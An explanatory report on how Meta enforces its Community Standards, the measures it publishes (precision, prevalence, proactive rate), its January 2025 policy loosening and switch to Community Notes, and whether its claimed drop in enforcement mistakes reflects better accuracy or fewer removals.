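# Meta's March 2026 shift to AI content enforcement and its 2025 content policy changes

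## How does Meta enforce its rules, and what do its measures count?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes rules on what people may post there, called the Community Standards. It enforces them by removing posts, showing them to fewer people, or disabling the accounts behind them. In January 2025 it loosened some of the rules and narrowed the range of violations it looks for on its own initiative because, it said, it was removing too much by mistake. On 19 March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of enforcement, and that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply human reviewers. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) presents the 2026 change as a way to build on the "positive results" of the 2025 one.

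Whether those results were positive depends a good deal on what is counted. Meta publishes several similar-sounding measures of its enforcement, and one can improve while another gets worse. Following a single post through the system makes them easier to tell apart.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a former classmate with an insulting caption. Software checks the post immediately. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires, lists three main kinds of tool. Rate limits stop accounts that post as fast as a bot. Matching software looks for exact or near copies of material that Meta has already found to break the rules, and usually removes them. Neither tool stops this post, because the photo is new and the account behaves normally. Classifiers, the third kind, are machine-learning models that each score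 how likely the post is to break one particular rule.

The score is only a prediction. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The system acts only if the score is above a threshold, which Meta sets. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by Meta staff, describes a set-up in which software removed the unambiguous cases by itself and people reviewed the rest of what it had flagged.

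The share of content that software removes on its own varies widely from rule to rule. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million non-advertising items from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. Nearly half of those items were spam, and software removed 99% of that spam. Without spam, the automated share drops to about 66%. The automated share was 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement.

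So if the classmate's photo is sent for review at all, it probably goes to a person. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's review queues, uses the term "job" for the review task created each time a classifier flags a post or a user reports one. Both kinds of job enter the same queues, and two users who report the same post at different times create two jobs. A report does not guarantee human review, because Meta's technology decides some user reports by itself, according to Meta (2024). Reports have mattered more since January 2025, when Meta began waiting for one before acting on less harmful content, as the digital rights group SMEX points out.

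Jobs do not wait in order of arrival. Meta ranks them by severity, by how fast the post is spreading, and by how likely it is to break a rule. Avadhanula and colleagues give a formula for what the ranking tried to maximise in 2022, which they call integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps a very serious post with a tiny audience from falling to the bottom of the ranking. An insult that thirty people will see still ranks far below a terrorist video. Meta ranks posts because reviewers are scarce. Avadhanula and colleagues report that around 15,000 reviewers handled more than 2 million pieces of content a day at the end of 2021.

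The reviewer who opens the job should have the right language and subject knowledge. Many reviewers work for outside vendors such as Accenture. The reviewer can leave the post up, take it down or pass it to a colleague. Hard cases can go to specialists inside Meta, according to its *How review teams work* (2024). A reviewer who removes a post also records which rule it broke, and Meta uses that label to train its classifiers, according to *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022).

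If Meta removes a post, the person who shared it can appeal. If Meta leaves it up after a report, the person who reported it can ask for another review. If the appeal fails, they may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its most difficult decisions. Meta sometimes removes content it should have kept and keeps content it should have removed. On Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, it received 2.25 million appeals against removals and restored 786,034 items after appeal, roughly one for every three appeals. People whose reports had failed filed 1.94 million complaints about ordinary content, and Meta then removed 190,252 items, about one for every ten complaints.

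### Four measures

An enforcement mistake, or false positive, is action against content that did not break the rules. A missed violation, or false negative, is content that breaks the rules and stays up. Precision depends on the number of mistakes, and recall depends on the number of missed violations. Prevalence and the proactive rate are neither precision nor recall, although people often read them as if they were.

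| Measure | Formula | Does Meta publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | removed items that broke the rules ÷ all removed items | Yes, since late 2025 |
| Recall | removed items that broke the rules ÷ all items that broke the rules | No |
| Prevalence | views of rule-breaking content ÷ all views of content | Yes, for some rules |
| Proactive rate | items acted on before any user report ÷ all items acted on | Yes |

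Precision is the share of Meta's enforcement actions that were correct. Nobody can recheck every removal, so Meta estimates precision from a sample of the content it acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label each sampled item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. Meta gives the result as a range because a different sample would have produced a slightly different answer. A precision of 98% to 99% means that between 9,800 and 9,900 of every 10,000 actions were right. This is a 95% confidence range, meaning that if Meta repeated the sampling 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges should contain the true figure. The measurement covers most, but not all, enforcement actions under the Community Standards.

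The labellers judge against Meta's own rules, so a removal under a bad rule still counts as correct. The overall percentage mostly reflects whatever Meta removes most of, so it shows very little about how often Meta wrongly removes political speech. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges this skew toward common violations. The company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of Facebook spam in a quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. To count wrongful removals, it therefore measures precision for each type of violation, multiplies each type's removals by its error rate (one minus precision), and adds up the results.

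Mistakes can also be expressed as a share of all content, which produces much smaller numbers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was wrong. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1% of all content people produced on the two platforms. The two figures are compatible because nearly all content was never at risk of removal.

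For the EU, Meta also reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so the 4.1% presumably covers a much wider mix of actions. Meta calls the rate only a rough indicator of accuracy, because some restored items did break the rules and some wrongly removed items are never restored.

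**Prevalence.** Here the sample comes from views. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares the method to testing the air for pollutants: staff draw a sample of the content people saw and label how much of it should not have been there. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to turn up in the sample than a post with one. Researchers at Pinterest use the same idea, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) writes it as a formula:

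prevalence = Σ(Cⱼ × Yⱼ) ÷ ΣCⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received in a day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21%, or 20 to 21 of every 10,000 views.

Meta bases prevalence on views, whereas *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes it as violations divided by the total amount of content. The paper also notes that Facebook's exact methods are unclear. Under a view-based measure, a platform could host many rule-breaking posts that hardly anyone sees and still report a low prevalence. A post that Meta removes after a day still adds to prevalence through the views it received before removal.

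The prevalence estimate has weaknesses. Some violations occur in only one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 items. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, the Facebook researchers Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) found that on many days a sample contained none of these, so they chose to report an upper bound instead. The estimate also depends on how reviewers label the samples. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity went from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling. Meta also said that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports on, so comparisons with earlier reports need some care. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021), the bullying figure deliberately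 leaves out cases that Meta can judge only with extra information, such as a report from the target, so the photo would not count if only the former classmate could tell that the caption was cruel.

The **proactive rate** is the share of the content Meta acts on that its systems found before any user did. Of Meta's measures, it sounds the most like recall. For the hate speech Meta removed, the rate was 23.6% when Meta began reporting on hate speech and over 97% by the time of its *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026) reports that the rate was also above 97% for the 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation material that Meta acted on worldwide in the first half of 2026.

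Meta calculates the 97% rate only from content it acted on, so the rate excludes posts that nobody found and doesn't show what share of all such material Meta catches. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) acknowledges this limit and adds that the rate ignores how many people saw a post before Meta detected it. The definition has also changed. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) reports that the rate rose for several types of violation in 2023 after the company stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported.

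Meta does not publish **recall**, the share of rule-breaking content that it catches. The overall figures on its *Cross-Policy Data* page are the volume of removals, precision and the number of false positives. A practical reason for the omission is that recall requires an estimate of all rule-breaking items, including those that no classifier or user noticed. Meta would have to sample and label content at large, and where violations are rare, the sample would have to be very large to include even a handful. The closest measure Meta publishes is prevalence.

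### What a threshold does

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. One classifier scores every post, and the company can set the classifier's threshold low or high.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 800 | 500 |
| Harmless posts removed | about 1,000 | about 50 |
| Rule-breaking posts missed | 200 | 500 |
| Precision | 800 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 44% | 500 ÷ 550 ≈ 91% |
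| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| Wrongful removals as a share of all posts | 0.1% | 0.005% |

The company cuts its mistakes by 95% and doubles its precision by raising the threshold, without improving the classifier. But it also leaves up 300 more rule-breaking posts, which someone who saw only the precision figures would not know. The bottom row shows that even at the low threshold, where most removals are wrong, the company could truthfully announce that it wrongly removes only one post in a thousand.

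The proactive rate would not show the change. If no user reports anything, every removal is proactive and the rate is 100% at both settings. Prevalence might show it, depending on how many views the missed violations get. If every post that stays up gets 100 views and removed posts get none, prevalence rises from 0.02% to 0.05%. But if the 300 extra missed violations get one view each, prevalence stays at about 0.02%, even though the company now misses half of all violations.

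Suppose the company builds a better classifier that removes 800 of the rule-breaking posts and only 80 harmless ones. Its precision is about 91%, the same as the old classifier's at its high threshold, but its recall is 80%. A company can reduce either mistakes or misses by moving a threshold, but doing so increases the other. Reducing both takes better judgement, from software or from people. Meta presented the 2025 changes mainly as a way to cut mistakes. It promises that the AI systems of 2026 will reduce both mistakes and misses, so precision alone is not enough to judge whether they work.

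### Timeline

- **7 January 2025:** Meta announces its looser rules and narrower enforcement, on the date that Meta (2026) gives in its EU disinformation report.
- **December 2025:** Meta publishes its first global precision figures with Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).
- **19 March 2026:** Meta sets out the move to AI-led enforcement and issues the first of its twice-yearly integrity reports.
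- **26 June 2026:** MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relays a report that Meta will send more of its human review work to large language models, general AI models that can compare a post with a written policy, by the end of the year.
- **7 October 2026:** The New Indian Express covers Meta's enforcement figures for the first half of 2026.

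## What did Meta change in January 2025?

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted a video about free expression on Facebook and Instagram, and Joel Kaplan, the company's new head of global policy, published an announcement titled *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. They announced that Meta was loosening some of its rules to allow posts it used to ban. It was also changing enforcement, so that it would search less hard for some posts it still banned.

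Meta's prevalence figures can fall when it drops a rule, even if people see exactly the same things, because posts that would have broken the rule no longer count as violations. If Meta keeps a rule but stops searching for violations, posts that break it still count, whether or not anyone finds them.

### The rewritten hate speech policy

Meta renamed its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct". It kept the two tiers of severity and the basic definition, a direct attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity. Tier 1 covers the attacks Meta considers worst, and also protects immigrants and refugees from them. Tier 2 covers insults, calls for exclusion and some other attacks, but doesn't protect people on the basis of immigration status alone.

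Most of the rewrite consists of changes to the lists inside those tiers. The change log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* preserves the deleted wording next to the new wording. Three of the changes look like this:

| Type of statement | Before 7 January 2025 | Since 7 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a group mentally ill | Meta banned it for every protected characteristic, with "mentally ill" and "insane" among the examples | Meta still bans it in general, but allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
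| Calling immigrants criminals | Tier 1 listed "thieves" and "bank robbers" as well as murderers and terrorists | Tier 1 lists only violent criminals and sexual predators; "basic criminality" is in Tier 2 |
| Declaring hatred of a group | Meta banned phrases such as "I hate" and "I despise" | Meta deleted that ban, but still bans saying that a group makes people sick ("make me vomit") |

The second change matters because Tier 2 does not cover immigrants. The Oversight Board's ruling on two anti-migrant posts, *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), explains that users may now write that most migrants are thieves, but still may not write that most are rapists.

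Meta also deleted its bans on denying that a protected group exists, comparing people to faeces or filth, comparing women to household objects, and referring to transgender people as "it". It widened the exceptions for calls to exclude people by sex or gender. The old published policy made an exception only for health and support groups. The new one adds bathrooms, sports and specific schools, and lets users argue for limits on who may teach or serve in the military or police.

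Meta's unpublished guidance already allowed some of this. Users could call for excluding people from sports on the basis of gender. They could also make such calls about bathrooms, but only after a specialist team had reviewed the post. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a majority of the Oversight Board welcomed the publication of these exceptions.

Meta still bans comparisons of Black people to farm equipment. It moved that example to its list of banned stereotypes, which also includes Blackface and Holocaust denial. Slurs and comparisons to animals also remain banned. Some accounts overstate the rewrite. For example, *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) incorrectly lists the farm equipment comparison among the things Meta now permits.

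Two days later, The Intercept obtained training materials that showed reviewers how to apply the new text. *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) quotes "I'm a proud racist" and "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as examples marked "Allow". Reviewers were to leave up "Migrants are no better than vomit" but remove "Muslims make me want to throw up", because only the second suggests that a group causes sickness. The materials also took a common anti-trans slur off the list of banned words. After publication, Meta told The Intercept that one example, which used that slur about a photo of a 17-year-old girl, should have been marked "Remove".

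Kaplan had complained that Meta's systems for managing content had become too complicated to enforce, but the new guidance still requires reviewers to make very fine distinctions. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), reviewers should remove a post calling a whole religious group "killers" but leave up one saying that members of the group "kill", because Meta treats the second as a statement about behaviour. The Board found that this distinction caused "significant confusion". This is a problem for accuracy as well as for users, because two careful reviewers could easily disagree about such a post, and Meta's estimates of its own mistakes depend on people applying the same distinctions.

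### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

Before 2025, outside fact-checking organisations rated the accuracy of posts on Meta's platforms. A "false" rating limited how many people saw a post. During riots in the UK in summer 2024, for example, fact-checkers rated several posts that gave a false name for the man who had killed three girls in Southport. Meta labelled the posts, stopped recommending them and demoted them in followers' feeds.

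Meta has ended this programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. A note goes through several steps, which Meta's *Community Notes* describes:

1. A contributor picks a public post and writes a note of up to 500 characters, with a link to a source. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account in good standing that is more than six months old.
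2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful". A person's ratings start to count only after they have rated ten notes.
3. Software compares the raters' histories. It publishes the note only if enough people who have usually disagreed with each other agree that this one is helpful.
4. For two weeks the note can disappear and come back as more ratings arrive. After that its status is fixed.

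The third step is unusual because a simple majority is not enough. Meta gives the example of notes on football videos. Alex and Harshita usually have similar views about football, so it means little when both like a note. Maria usually finds these notes unhelpful, so her approval is better evidence that a note will be useful to a wide range of people. When Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice, it explained that the number of approvals needed depends on who is rating and how many people who usually disagree with each other approve the note (Oversight Board, *Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025).

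A note doesn't reduce the number of people who see a post, so Meta removed the penalty for dubious claims in the US as well as changing who judges them. Advertisements cannot receive notes. Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

Requiring agreement across camps protects against a partisan majority, but it also keeps most notes from appearing. Meta tested the feature in March 2025 and introduced it in April. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reports that, according to figures Meta gave later that year, more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, of which 6%, or roughly 900, had been published. The low rate is partly intended, since the design should reject bad notes, but 900 is a tiny number for platforms of this size.

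Notes can also be slow to appear. The Oversight Board cited research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, on X, which already had a similar system during the UK riots. Five accounts that had pushed false information about the attack shared 1,060 posts in just over a week, and one of those posts had a note. The accounts were chosen because they had spread false information, and many of their posts may not have needed a correction, so the result isn't a general success rate. But it does suggest that notes work poorly in a crisis that lasts days. In a later opinion on Meta's own programme, the Board said that publication delays and the small number of notes raised "serious doubts" about using the programme against harmful misinformation.

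### Narrower enforcement

Meta justified the enforcement changes with Kaplan's estimate that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%. Outsiders had no good way to check the estimate because Meta was not yet publishing precision figures.

The largest change was to proactive enforcement. Meta had been using automated systems to search for violations of all its rules. From January 2025, it would concentrate those systems on high-severity violations: terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, such as the insulting photo of a former classmate, it would wait for a user to report the post before acting.

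Under parts of the bullying policy, which Meta did not rewrite, a private adult must personally report a post about them before Meta will treat it as a violation. The Oversight Board worried that less automated detection would increase the burden on people targeted this way, and recommended letting them nominate trusted people to report for them.

A report also works only if the person or system reviewing it understands the post. The three posts in the Board's UK riots ruling show how this can fail. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. Users reported all three, but Meta's automated tools found no violation in any of them, and automated systems confirmed those decisions when the users appealed. No human at Meta looked at the posts until the Board took up the cases. Meta then removed the call to attack mosques. This happened in 2024, before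 the new approach, which depends more on the same reporting process.

Meta also announced several changes to what happens once its systems or users have flagged a post:

- Software would need more confidence that a post broke a rule before removing it, which means a higher threshold.
- Meta would demote fewer posts merely because software suspected a violation.
- In more cases, several reviewers would have to agree before Meta took a post down.
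- Large language models would give a second opinion on some posts before Meta acted.
- More staff would handle appeals.

Requiring several reviewers to agree, like raising a threshold, reduces wrongful removals but leaves more rule-breaking posts up. Suppose each reviewer wrongly condemns 10% of harmless posts and correctly condemns 90% of rule-breaking ones. If Meta removes a post only when two such reviewers agree, and their errors are independent, it removes 1% of the harmless posts and 81% of the rule-breaking ones. Real reviewers probably find the same posts confusing, so the gain would be smaller. Letting a language model block removals involves the same trade-off, unless the model is more accurate than the system it checks. Appeals correct mistakes afterwards, so they need not make Meta's initial decisions more lenient.

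The announcement included some investment in making better decisions, but its biggest changes meant Meta would act less often. How many more violations Meta would miss depended largely on how reliably users reported them.

### What applied outside the United States

The new rules applied worldwide and covered Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has long described its hate speech policy as the same for everyone on Facebook. National law can still require Meta to remove a post that its own rules allow. The new policy includes a note on how users in the European Union can request removal under their country's hate speech laws. Schneider connects this note to the fact that several kinds of newly permitted speech are illegal in most European countries.

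In April 2025, the Board described both the policy and the enforcement changes as "being rolled out globally". It asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries with armed conflicts or other crises.

Of the January 2025 changes, only the end of fact-checking was limited to the US. By September 2026, Meta had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries but was not yet publishing notes there. Its fact-checking programme continued there and in the other countries where it operated.

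### Free speech or politics?

Zuckerberg (2025) explained the changes in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, saying that it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression". He also said that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship. Kaplan argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they could say on television or in Congress. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, wrote that the changes closely matched recommendations it had made in 2024.

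Many observers linked the changes to Donald Trump's return to the presidency, which came thirteen days after the announcement. Fortune (2025) noted that Zuckerberg cited "recent elections" as a catalyst. It also quoted Ben Leiner, an academic, who called the move a tactic to win favour with the incoming administration and save money on moderation. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that the move was "the open political capture of Facebook". Kaplan's background encouraged this reading, since he had been a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House and Meta's long-time link to American conservatives.

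The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that had criticised Meta for more than a decade for removing too much content, supported some of the changes and criticised others. Its first response welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems made many mistakes, but EFF wanted Meta to keep professional fact-checkers alongside Community Notes. It also criticised Meta's plan to reduce worries about bias by moving content teams from California to Texas, because it thought the move would just replace one perceived bias with another.

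EFF had written this before seeing the new hate speech rules. On 9 January it said that reacting to "essentially a marketing video" had been a mistake, and condemned the new rules as an attempt to appease the new administration. It still supported the enforcement changes in theory, including the additional appeals staff, but wanted Meta to hire more reviewers who knew local languages and cultures. In 2015, as violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar grew, Facebook had two moderators who spoke Burmese.

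EFF's split verdict seems about right. The political explanation fits the rule changes well. A principled objection to policing insults does little to explain why Meta would permit claims that gay and transgender people are mentally ill while banning the same claims about Christians or Muslims. The new exceptions match the subjects of American political argument quite closely. But complaints about wrongful removals long predated the election and came from artists, sex workers, LGBTQ groups and Palestinian advocates as well as conservatives, so Meta had reasons to act on them whoever was president.

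Even so, the enforcement changes did not address some of the errors that had bothered EFF most. EFF cited a 2020 document reporting that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. Meta kept its automated searches for terrorism and other high-severity violations.

### The Oversight Board's rulings

The Oversight Board reacted mildly at first, saying it "looked forward to working with Meta" on the changes (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It became more critical on 23 April 2025, when it published decisions in 11 cases, its first since the announcement. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without telling the public what, if anything, it had done beforehand to identify risks to human rights. Normally Meta would take a change of this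 size through an internal policy forum and consult the people it affected.

The Board objected mainly to how Meta had made the changes. It said the January rules had not altered the outcome of any of its rulings on individual posts. A majority let Meta keep up two videos that misgendered transgender people and two posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag. A majority also ordered Meta to remove the two anti-migrant posts, and the Board was unanimous that all three riot posts should come down. Two shorter decisions covered a drag artist's video that Meta had wrongly removed and a dehumanising comment about people with Down syndrome that it had failed to catch.

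Meta welcomed the Oversight Board decisions that left up or restored posts but did not address the ones that called for removals, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its 17 recommendations do not. The recommendations included assessing how the new policy affected LGBTQ people, immigrants and people in poorer countries, and reporting progress every six months.

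In June, Meta responded in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a page it updates as the case proceeds. It said it had assessed the risks before 7 January and had taken into account safeguards such as its other policies and user reports. It did not give the assessment's findings, and it promised only to consider whether the Board's request was feasible. Citing user reports as a safeguard is a little circular, because the 7 January announcement had made Meta more dependent on them.

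The Board had also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy, saying that it presents being transgender as an ideology. Meta said in June that it would consider other wording. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reports that Meta later told the Board it was not removing the word.

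## Did Meta make fewer mistakes after the changes?

Meta probably did make fewer mistakes after the changes. It almost certainly removes fewer harmless posts than it did at the end of 2024. There is much weaker evidence that any given removal is now more likely to be right. Much of the improvement, and possibly all of it, came from removing less content.

Meta (2026) presented its move to AI-led enforcement as building on these "positive results". The results support that move less if they came mostly from reduced enforcement rather than from better judgments about posts.

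### The figures Meta published

Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who had already written in December 2024 that "our error rates are too high". In January 2025, Kaplan estimated that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds the important qualification that this estimate left out the company's actions against large-scale spam attacks.

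Meta then reported its progress in stages.

| Date | What Meta reported | Area | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Mistakes cut in half | United States | Last quarter of 2024 |
| 27 August 2025 | Mistakes down by more than 75% "on a weekly basis" | United States | The start of its efforts |
| 11 December 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram | Worldwide | No earlier figure |
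| 19 March 2026 | Rate of mistakes steady in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a bug | Worldwide | Third quarter of 2025 |

The May and August figures are percentage falls, and Meta did not disclose how many mistakes it had made in the US before or after. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which contains the 75% figure, Meta promised global data on mistakes for the next quarter. It published the data in December, but as precision figures, which measure how accurate enforcement is at one moment. Without a precision figure for 2024, nobody outside Meta can calculate how much precision changed.

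Kaplan's estimate, the closest thing to a 2024 figure, corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%. Instagram's "more than 87%" could fall within that range, and Facebook's "more than 90%" is above it. The error rate may therefore have halved since December 2024 or barely changed.

The bug in the last quarter of 2025 shows how quickly automated mistakes can accumulate. Meta reported that false positives more than doubled for "a very brief period". It did not explain what had gone wrong, how long the problem lasted or which posts it affected. If false positives doubled for one week of a thirteen-week quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 8%, so a serious failure could barely change the quarterly average.

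### The 90% claim and the count of wrongful removals

A larger figure circulated in December 2025. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a short news summary, attributes to Meta's third-quarter report the claim that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide since January. Meta's own overview of that quarter doesn't include this claim. It reports only that mistakes in the US had continued to fall, and it gives "more than 90%" as Facebook's precision. Nightingale, who covered the same release, puts the reduction at 75%, the figure from August. The 90% reduction is best treated as a second-hand claim. It may come from a statement Meta made elsewhere, or someone may have confused it with the precision figure.

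The counts of wrongful removals have better support. Nightingale and Particle.news both reported more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Meta's overview omits these counts as well, but its Cross-Policy Data page includes false-positive counts, and the numbers fit the precision figures.

Facebook wrongly removed 36.5 million items. If those were 10% of its removals, it removed about 365 million items in total. Instagram wrongly removed 16.2 million, which at an error rate of 13% means about 125 million removals. Together, the two platforms removed roughly 490 million items in three months, or somewhat more if precision was a little above the minimum Meta gave. About 53 million of those removals were mistakes, or around 4 million a week.

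Meta's preferred figure was that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items people produced. That was true, since 53 million mistakes would be less than 0.03% of 200 billion items, but that many mistakes is still more than half a million wrongful removals a day.

### The steps Meta credits

In May 2025 Meta listed some of what it had done in the US:

- It audited its automated systems to find those that made too many mistakes, and turned them off while it worked on them.
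- It gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate.
- It required more confidence before removing a post, by raising thresholds and sometimes adding layers of review.

Language models played a smaller part. Meta used them to remove posts from the review queues when it was highly confident that the posts didn't break any rules, which left reviewers more time for the rest. In December, Meta credited the continuing trend to "more targeted deployment of automated systems".

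Turning off an inaccurate system can prevent many mistakes while leaving only a few more rule-breaking posts up. Suppose one system removes 80 posts a day, 5% of them by mistake, and another removes 20, 60% of them by mistake. Together they make 16 mistakes in 100 removals. Turning off the second system cuts mistakes by 75%, to 4 a day, but cuts removals by only 20%. The 8 rule-breaking posts it removed each day would then stay up.

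Meta may have got its results this way, and it would deserve credit if it did. But in the example, precision also rises from 84% to 95%. A company that cuts its mistakes mainly by removing its worst systems should end up with very high precision, and Meta reported figures of only around 90%.

### Better decisions or fewer decisions?

The number of mistakes depends on how much Meta removes and on how often it is wrong:

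mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

In explaining its false-positive count, Meta says that mistakes increase when it acts on more content, even if precision is stable. By the same reasoning, acting on less content reduces mistakes even if precision doesn't improve.

The formula can be used to test the claimed reductions, such as the 90% drop in mistakes. This calculation assumes that 10% of removals are wrong now, in line with the precision figures. If 20% were wrong in December 2024, the pessimistic end of Kaplan's estimate, better accuracy halved the number of mistakes. Removals must then have fallen by 80%, to a fifth of their earlier level, to produce the rest of the drop. If only 10% were wrong in December 2024, accuracy did not improve and removals must have fallen by 90%.

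| Claimed fall in mistakes | Fall in removals if the error rate went from 20% to 10% | Fall in removals if the error rate stayed at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 50% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 90% |

So on the most generous assumption, better accuracy alone could explain the halving of mistakes that Meta reported in May, but not the later figures. To cut mistakes by 90% while removing as much as before, Meta would have had to lower the share of its removals that were mistakes from 20% to 2%.

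All of this assumes that the numbers cover the same things, and they probably don't.

The biggest difficulty is that Kaplan's estimate left out large spam attacks, while Meta's method for counting false positives includes spam, which makes up a large part of what Meta removes. Suppose that half of all removals in 2025 were spam and that 95% of those were correct. The overall average would then be 90% if 85% of other removals were correct, which is the middle of Kaplan's range. In that case, Meta's decisions about ordinary posts would be no more accurate than in 2024. If spam removals were less accurate than other removals, including them would instead understate Meta's accuracy on ordinary posts.

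The 50% and 75% figures are for the US, but the precision figures are global, so precision may have improved more in the US than the global figures show. Accuracy varies a lot between languages, as the EU overturn rates for Slovenian and Maltese illustrate, and Meta made its corrections in the US first. If US precision rose from 80% to 95%, mistakes would fall by 75% even if removals did not. Meta has not given a separate precision figure for the US, so this is only a possibility.

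A "weekly" comparison also lets Meta choose which weeks to compare. Meta did not name the weeks or give the number of mistakes in either. Starting from an unusually bad week would make the fall look larger than a comparison of whole quarters would.

The rule changes also complicate the comparison, because a removal counts as a mistake if the current rules allow the post. When Meta permits something it used to ban, software that still follows the old rule will wrongly remove posts that it was correct to remove before. Meta would have to retrain or switch off that software to keep mistakes from increasing.

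### How much less did Meta remove?

Meta's totals show a much smaller drop in removals than 80% or 90%. According to Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*, Meta removed nearly 2.4 billion items in the last quarter of 2024 and about 1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2025, a fall of a third.

Even that fall has little to do with ordinary posts. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives separate figures for spam and fake accounts, and these two categories make up nearly all of the fall. The breakdown below assumes that the total includes fake accounts, which is likely given the size of the numbers.

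| Removals | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Facebook accounts | 1.4 billion | 1 billion | −400 million |
| Facebook spam | 730 million | 366 million | −364 million |
| Everything else, by subtraction | about 270 million | about 230 million | about −40 million |
| Total | nearly 2.4 billion | about 1.6 billion | about −800 million |

The "everything else" row is only a rough guide, because the rounding in the totals could be larger than the change. But it shows why the fall of a third is poor evidence about the halving of US mistakes. That fall includes fake accounts, which are not posts, and spam, although Kaplan's error estimate left out large spam attacks. If other removals fell by about 15%, and the US followed the same pattern, Meta could have halved its mistakes only by cutting its error rate by about 40%. On this reading, the early results look better for Meta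 than its critics said.

Totals also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the January changes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals of fake accounts rose from 631 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 1 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Later in 2025 they rose from 692 million in the third quarter to 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to Meta's EU disinformation report. In the first quarter of 2025 a bug reduced removals of organised hate on Facebook, and an adjustment to detection increased spam removals on Instagram.

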